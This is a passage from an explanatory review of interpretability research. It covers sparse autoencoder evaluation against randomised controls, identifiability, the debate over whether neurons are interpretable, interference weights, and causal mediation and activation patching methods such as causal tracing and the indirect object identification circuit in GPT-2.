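The reconstruction score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The researchers measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one, which is 1 when the two point the same way.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK matched only 3 with a similarity above 0.8. TopK, the fourth design, recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active entries, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

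In real text some features are much rarer than others, so in a second test the chance that a feature was active ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four designs now had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. By a rough calculation from the stated frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features, including any that matter for safety.

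The test was hard because the data had only 100 dimensions. With 20 of 3,200 features active, the formula k log(n/k) gives about 101 dimensions, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in their own experiments that recovery began to work at roughly twice the formula's value. Even a solver with the true dictionary might therefore have struggled to find the features' strengths. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so the directions were learnable in that case, and the reconstruction score did not reveal that the other designs had missed them.

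### Random parts that score nearly as well

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three autoencoders with restricted training. The frozen decoder kept its random starting directions, and the frozen encoder kept its random starting weights. Training could change the soft-frozen decoder's directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. If the standard measures detect learned features, fully trained autoencoders should score clearly better than these three.

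They used four measures. Explained variance was one. To score interpretability, a language model described an entry from the texts that activated it most, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. Sparse probing tested whether the single best entry could identify a concept such as positive sentiment. Causal editing replaced some of the entries for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. These are the results for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 73,728 entries on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

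| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the best handicapped version scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training and 0.5 for guessing. Its entries included sensible concepts, such as expressions about future deadlines. The results were similar for JumpReLU and TopK, so TopK's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to a real model. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance.

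The headline comparison somewhat favors the random versions because it uses the best one for each measure. No single random version matched full training on every measure, and the two fully frozen versions reconstructed activations much worse. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. But on some measures, training improves the score so little that a high score is almost no evidence that the dictionary is right.

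The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of its entries could reach a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out close matches, but an entry that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so training could have put a substantial part of a real feature into each entry. Even when entries had to keep a similarity of 0.95 with their starting directions, which kept the causal editing score at 0.68, a similarity of 0.31 with a feature remained possible. The frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and its causal editing score was clearly lower.

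Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also report the scores of the three handicapped versions. Others have randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that trained and randomised models also produce similar scores in many settings.

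### Does the tool fail, or the theory?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that autoencoders' failures on new combinations of features are not evidence against the superposition hypothesis. Given the right dictionary, their solver recovered the features almost perfectly from the same activations, so the activations contained the information and the theory of recovery was correct. They think researchers need a better way to learn dictionaries at scale.

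This diagnosis is convincing for the artificial experiments, where the researchers generated the activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, so a correct dictionary existed by construction. Nobody knows whether one exists for a language model. Shi and colleagues describe a counting task in which a model represents a quantity along a curve, and a dictionary splits that curve into many separate directions. They also note that a wider dictionary adds candidate directions but doesn't establish that any of them are the model's own features.

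The theory is also much less helpful when the dictionary is unknown. Learning the best dictionary is computationally intractable in general, and under weak conditions several different dictionaries fit the data equally well. Interpretability researchers have to learn the dictionary, so the defence of a theorem about known dictionaries does not give them the guarantee they need.

### Attempts to restore identifiability

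A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it, apart from the order and sign of its entries. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) added a loss that ranks the entries by how often they are active. They proved that the best possible solution then recovers the true dictionary in the right order, assuming, as compressed sensing does, that no two sufficiently sparse combinations of entries produce the same activation. On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the learned directions had an average similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for a standard autoencoder. On Gemma-2-2B, the highest-ranked entries agreed better between training runs than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, but average agreement over the whole dictionary was worse.

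*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability as agreement between runs, which researchers can measure without knowing the true features. If two runs disagree, at least one must be wrong about the true features, but agreement doesn't prove that a dictionary is right. The paper also proves that even when runs agree perfectly on the dictionary, how strongly each feature is active can remain undetermined. For example, two autoencoders could both learn the directions (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "ball" and (1, 1) for "car", yet one could read the activation (1, 1) as a car and the other as a dog with a ball.

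The restricted isometry property would prevent such collisions. Checking it in full is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that arise from pairs of inputs in the data. They proved that if two autoencoders satisfy this weaker condition and rebuild the activations accurately, and the combinations are varied enough, then their dictionaries and strengths must nearly agree. The guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution.

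They then made three cumulative changes to a TopK autoencoder. They allowed negative strengths, penalised overlap between entries likely to be active together, and replaced the one-pass encoder with five rounds of refinement. The table gives the overlap between the sets of entries that two runs activated for the same input, where 1 means the sets were identical. Pythia-160M is a language model and DINOv2 is an image model.

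| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With five-round encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

With the better encoder, the runs agreed almost perfectly on artificial data but less than with the standard version on both real models. The better encoder also rebuilt the real activations most accurately, so Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of optimising it. Alternatively, real activations may have several sparse descriptions that are about equally good, which would give a more powerful encoder more of them to choose from. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

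*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) changed the assumptions about the data instead. An image model divides a photograph into patches, and the standard loss treats each patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change it. As a result, one entry may cover part of a dog while other entries cover the rest. The paper's Spatial-SAE splits the strengths into a part that neighbouring patches tend to share and a part for local detail such as edges. It recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings, although the researchers generated those data with the kind of spatial structure the method assumes. On DINOv2, its entries matched whole objects and regions more closely, but it reproduced fine detail less accurately.

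## The dispute over neurons and learned features

Researchers accepted the difficulties of learning a dictionary because they thought individual neurons were too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped persuade them of this and had helped find the first examples of superposition. In October 2026 he changed his mind, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argues that he and the field misread those examples. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons and connections without first training a second network to untangle them.

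### Cats, cars and dogs again

The first example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues had ruled out a shared shape because their optimised images showed whiskers and furry legs. Cammarata now thinks the neuron does detect a shared shape, a sharp V that opens outwards. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also excite the neuron, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

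雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* attributes the whiskers to the method. It explains that the program adds anything that raises the activation, and that ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that traces of them appeared in the images. Cammarata's newer version keeps the optimisation closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron. The flames and water jets are better evidence than the new images because they have little in common with a cat or a car except the shape. The test that Olah and colleagues used for curve detectors would also suit this neuron, using plain drawings of Vs and photographs of cats in which no V is visible.

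The second example, a car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons, is more important because the word "superposition" was introduced with it. Olah and colleagues assumed that later neurons would read the car feature back out of that combination. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination". According to 雷峰网, his team traced and ablated the circuit and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, whether dogs or cars. Cammarata says this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that he knows of no other published one. This considerably weakens the evidence from InceptionV1, but the toy models of superposition never depended on that evidence.

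### A cleaner network and a different explanation

The larger problem was that researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture. He retrained the network with later improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 describes the retrained network as a ConvNeXt, a design with residual connections, which let each layer add to earlier results instead of replacing them. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had less specific neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car.

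So a network of this size doesn't have to become unreadable. But the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it, and a clean second network can't show why the first was messy. To explain that, he watches neurons develop during training, where he sees a pattern he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and then adds others, each related to the last. In a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

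Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which meanings share a neuron. Under superposition, the network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings barely helps predict the others. Under recursive generalization, a chain of resemblances connects them. But such a chain can connect almost anything. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli could invent a chain to link them. The explanation is convincing only if the intermediate steps appear during training in the right order, or if people can predict a neuron's later meanings from its earlier ones.

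Cammarata also tried to force superposition by cutting one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining. The 10 neurons did not take on unrelated features. One, for example, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This test is weaker than it seems, because Elhage and colleagues found superposition when features were rare, and curves are common in photographs. Their networks also had to reconstruct every feature separately, whereas an image classifier can merge related curves and lose only the information about angle. Their basic experiments were limited too, because the features were independent of one another and the networks had no similarities between features to generalise from.

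### What "90%" measures

Most of the attention went to an estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in Qwen models multiply two weighted sums of their inputs x:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If g·x is 4, the first factor is about 3.9, so the activation is about 7.9 when u·x is 2 and −7.9 when u·x is −2. A neuron can therefore respond strongly in both the positive and negative directions, and Cammarata calls each direction a pole. In preliminary audits, his team estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and the team does not yet understand 2–4%.

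In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. The tools have improved, however. DeepTech深科技 describes a test in which AI agents used written explanations of 200 randomly chosen neurons to compose new texts. Where the explanations could be evaluated, 76% of the texts meant to excite a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of texts that were similar in meaning but should have left it inactive. Including these similar texts makes the test demanding, but it can't reveal a use of the neuron that the explanation omits.

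*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises three sceptical replies that MIT Technology Review reported. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models, and that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

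Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Hilton was estimating how much of a model's workings people understand and Cammarata was estimating how many of its neurons they can label. Similarly, a list of what each transistor in a chip does would leave most of the chip's programs unexplained.

### Testing neurons in one model

Potts's objection had more force in October than a month later, when Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to only a few experts.

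They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. If the model had spread its information thinly over many weakly active neurons, the loss should have risen much more. But the result doesn't establish that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that fired strongly for cats on one page and for tax law on another would pass the same test.

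Tigges and colleagues investigated what neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations by these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. A second model that saw only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a passage about Colorado, for example, has little in common with most other passages. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the model is wrong 5% of the time on both activating and non-activating passages, then among 100,000 passages it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995.

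The researchers also ran two more demanding tests of the descriptions. In the first, they removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with values simulated from its description. In the range where the neuron was highly active, this undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. In the second, agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives strong activations. They are less informative about weak activations, which have little effect on average but could affect a particular answer.

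The results also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results hold for gibberish, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The illusion in BERT showed the same dependence, since a neuron's apparent theme changed with the dataset. This matters most for safety because dangerous behaviour may appear only on unusual inputs.

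### How many neurons one prediction needs

Both publications came from Goodfire, which, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership. That makes outside tests especially valuable. In one of them, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. These are the results for the models without experts:

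| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. Whether this makes larger models "cleaner" depends on the purpose. The falling share suggests that neurons are becoming more specialised, but explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma model still means accounting for 286,000 neurons, even if every one has a perfect label.

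The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. inneratom-ai has not yet checked for this effect in the model Goodfire used, where routing depends less on the token itself.

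None of this rules out short explanations of particular behaviours. As inneratom-ai acknowledges, the research lab Transluce had shown in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful. A circuit for one behaviour can leave out neurons that serve other purposes on the same token, whereas the 2.9% limit covers everything that contributes to the prediction.

### Interference between clear units

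Even if every neuron had a clear label, the connections between neurons could still mislead. Units in different layers communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are signals to carry. If one unit writes along a direction w and another reads along a direction r, the effective connection between them is r·w, which researchers call a virtual weight. Suppose the token "IN" writes (2, 1), the possible next token "E" reads along (1, 0), and "utions" reads along (1, 1) because that suits the tokens it normally follows. The virtual weights are 2 for "E" and 3 for "utions", so the larger weight favours "utions", which makes no sense after "IN".

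In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found this case in a one-layer model they had trained at Anthropic. On the direct path from input to output, the largest virtual weight from "IN" favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. They call a weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour an interference weight. The example is persuasive because its units are tokens, which don't have to be extracted with an autoencoder. It is evidence of superposition in the residual stream, regardless of what is true of neurons.

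To separate useful connections from interference, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each virtual weight affects the model's output. For a sample of weights, they also measured whether removing each one raises or lowers the loss. The tiny model's 2.9 million parameters expanded into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the smallest estimated effects raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million connections. Nearly half of the sampled weights appeared to help at least slightly, so better filtering alone probably wouldn't leave a readable circuit. The researchers suspect that different units would allow a sparser description, and some of the learned features they used in place of neurons were themselves polysemantic.

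In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests how the findings fit together. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the theory borrowed from compressed sensing still applies to the residual stream. Reading circuits directly, as he proposes, would then require measuring what each connection does on real inputs, because the weights alone can point to the wrong connections.

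### Facts and definitions

Experiments can settle several of these disagreements. Researchers can test whether the cat-and-car neuron responds to a plain V, whether later neurons use the supposed hidden car, and whether Goodfire's descriptions still work on unusual inputs. To test the 90% estimate, inneratom-ai plans a labelling study.

But that estimate also depends on how people count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose the activations are 10, 3 and 2. The neuron counts as responding to one thing if the cut-off is 5 and to three if it is 1, unless we group all three as "the age of steamships" and count them as one. Two researchers could therefore agree about every activation and still report different percentages. Cammarata concedes this, and says the precise score matters less than why things share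 a neuron.

Researchers can test that question without counting concepts. They could show judges pairs of inputs that excite the same neuron, mixed with pairs that excite different neurons, and see how often the judges identify the same-neuron pairs. If features share neurons arbitrarily, the judges should do little better than chance.

Tigges and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking how the network uses a neuron's activation instead of whether the neuron's inputs seem alike to a person. If later neurons use the activation in the same way for a cat and a car, the neuron has one function, even if English has no word for it. The researchers still have to decide how similar two uses must be to count as the same, but they can change the activation and measure the effect.

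## Causal inference: patching activations to trace effects

### A system whose equations are all known

Changing an activation and measuring what happens is an intervention, and causal inference studies what can be learned from interventions. Its basic tool is the structural causal model, a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. An intervention, written do(X = x), deletes the equation for X, sets X to x and leaves the other equations alone. This differs from observing that X equals x. For example, patients who take a drug may be sicker than those who don't, so their recovery rates reflect the illness as well as the drug. Assigning the drug by coin toss removes the illness's influence on who takes it.

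The program that runs a neural network contains all the equations that determine its activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats a network, together with a distribution of inputs, as a structural causal model whose variables are the activations. Medical researchers don't know the equations for the systems they study, so they have to estimate effects from data.

Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without a drug, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers studying a neural network avoid this problem because they can rerun the network on the same sentence, with and without a change to its activations.

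### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first presented in 2001, considers a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable that carries part of the effect from cause to outcome. Let X be the drug, Z the aspirin and Y the recovery. Write x\* for no drug and x for the drug, and let Z_x be the amount of aspirin a patient takes when X = x. Averaging over patients,

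total effect = E(Y_x) − E(Y_x\*)

natural direct effect = E(Y_x,Z_x\*) − E(Y_x\*)

natural indirect effect = E(Y_x\*,Z_x) − E(Y_x\*).

For the direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Sander Greenland defined the direct effect in 1992 and called it "pure", and Pearl later adopted the definition and renamed it "natural".

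Suppose every patient takes aspirin if and only if they take the drug, and recovery follows Y = 2X + Z + 4XZ.

| Drug | Aspirin | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |

The total effect is 7, the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 1. These last two add up to only 3 because the other 4 points require the drug and aspirin together. Without the term 4XZ, the model would be linear and the two effects would add up to the total. In general, Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change withdraws the drug but keeps the aspirin, so recovery falls from 7 to 1. Its direct effect is therefore −6, and the total effect is 1 − (−6) = 7.

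If the drug worked only with aspirin, so that Y = XZ, the total effect would be 1 while the direct and indirect effects would both be zero. Such interactions are common in networks, so a component with no indirect effect may still be essential.

These quantities are hard to estimate in medicine because a researcher would have to know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if given the drug. Pearl needed independence assumptions to estimate them from experiments, and he showed that even stronger assumptions aren't always enough to estimate effects along a particular path. In a network, a researcher can run both inputs, save the activations and combine them freely. Causal inference's most demanding assumptions therefore became unnecessary, and its methods carried over to interpretability much more fully than those of compressed sensing. But researchers still have to choose which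 inputs to compare, which components to treat as mediators and how to measure the output.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied these definitions to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the place of aspirin. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In their worked example, this gave 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it had for "man".

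To study attention heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as a nurse and a farmer. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six heads they selected were in layers 4 and 5. A version with random weights showed no such concentration, which is evidence that training produced it.

On the profession prompts, the effects of changing each neuron in this model separately added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another. Some of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If 100 neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.05, regardless of the others, their separate effects would add up to 5, but together they would multiply it by about 131. Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust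 to other measures, so this may not fully explain the gap.

Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularising causal interpretability and encouraging researchers to trace behaviours to specific components.

### Activation patching as a procedure

The indirect effect became the basis of activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of a model:

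1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads a prompt that calls for a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean value.

The output measure is usually the logit difference, LD, which is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The normalised effect is

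(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 1 means patching the component fully restored the clean result, and 0 means it restored nothing. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component and plots the results.

Some researchers patch in the opposite direction, putting corrupted activations into the clean run, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose the dog classifier's score is max(face, fur). Copying either activation from a dog photograph into the run on a photograph of an empty room raises the score from 0 to 1, but copying either activation from the empty room into the run on the dog photograph leaves the score at 1. If the score is face × fur instead, only copying from the empty room changes it. Patching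 in clean activations therefore identifies parts that are sufficient for the answer, while patching in corrupted ones identifies parts that are necessary.

Patching every neuron at every position would take millions of runs in a large model. Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a shortcut, which estimates each effect as

(a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a,

where a is the activation, m is the output measure and the derivative comes from the corrupted run. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once. The method relies on the same linear approximation as a saliency map and can fail in the same way. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1), and a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. The true effect is 2, but the derivative at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching to choose candidates and then patch those in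 full.

### Causal tracing and the location of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching they called causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". They then restored the clean activation at one token and one layer and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

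Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the layers of neurons (MLP layers) accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored early activations while holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The early activations then lost their effect, so they must have been acting through those MLPs.

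Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they treated the second weight matrix W of one MLP as a memory in which a key k for the subject retrieves a value v = Wk. Their editing method, ROME, slightly changes W so that the key for the Space Needle retrieves a value that makes the model answer "Paris", while disturbing other keys as little as possible. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases. Ordinary training of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so the success rate alone was weak evidence for the hypothesis. Meng and colleagues relied more on the finding that ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases without changing facts about other subjects.

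### The indirect object identification circuit

Causal tracing finds which parts of a model matter but doesn't explain how they work together. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. One prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm would find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

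To trace the algorithm, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which changes one component's influence on chosen receivers and leaves its other influences alone. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. To test a head, they gave the receivers its output from the second version, kept the other heads on the path at their original values, and recomputed everything after the receivers. This measures the head's effect along a particular path, a kind of effect that Pearl found especially hard to estimate from data. They worked backwards from the output, looking for the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

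They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Send a similar signal, using the marks left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
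| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

There are three name movers, two negative name movers, eight backup name movers, four S-inhibition heads and two previous token heads. The remaining heads are duplicate token heads and induction heads.

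Wang and colleagues also had evidence besides patching. On average, the name movers directed 59% of their attention to the right name. When the researchers simulated each name mover attending entirely to some name, that name was among the head's five most favoured words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads relied mainly on the position of the first "John" and less on the name itself. So these heads pass along a pointer to a word, which is unexpected given the simple algorithm.

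To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit, without the negative and backup heads, differed from the model by only 0.1, so it was at least as faithful by this measure even though it left out heads that affect the answer.

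Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. The larger circuit passed when they removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One difficulty was redundancy. When they removed all three name movers, the backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%, an early example of what others later called the hydra effect.

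The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the share of cases in which the model favored the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they added an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

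The explanation also has a large gap because it doesn't cover the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first. The 87% therefore measures how well the 26 heads work with the help of unexplained MLPs.

### Different corruptions find different parts

Zhang and Nanda repeated parts of both studies with different settings. For factual recall, they compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time and added up the effects, the peak was lower, and no single layer stood out much.

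Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise takes a model outside its normal range, and they tested this on the indirect object circuit. On clean sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they attended to the other name. After noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Noise had apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information, so Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible.

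The choice of output measure also affects which heads can be detected. With a swap, the average probability of the original answer fell to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. As a result, measuring probability missed one of the two negative name movers, which the logit difference revealed. The logit difference is also unaffected by heads that raise the scores of all names equally, which makes it useful for finding the heads that determine which name the model outputs.

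Even the choice of which word to corrupt changes the result. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed most of the name movers. When they corrupted the first mention of each name instead, almost every technique found all three. Both results are valid, because patching can trace only information that differs between the two prompts, so each result is specific to its pair of prompts.

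Faithfulness scores have the same limitation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found them highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers remove the rest of the model, and concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. For the 87% score, the averages came from sentences with the same grammatical structure, so the circuit had to choose a name but did not have to predict that a name would come next.

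### Locating a fact doesn't show where to edit it

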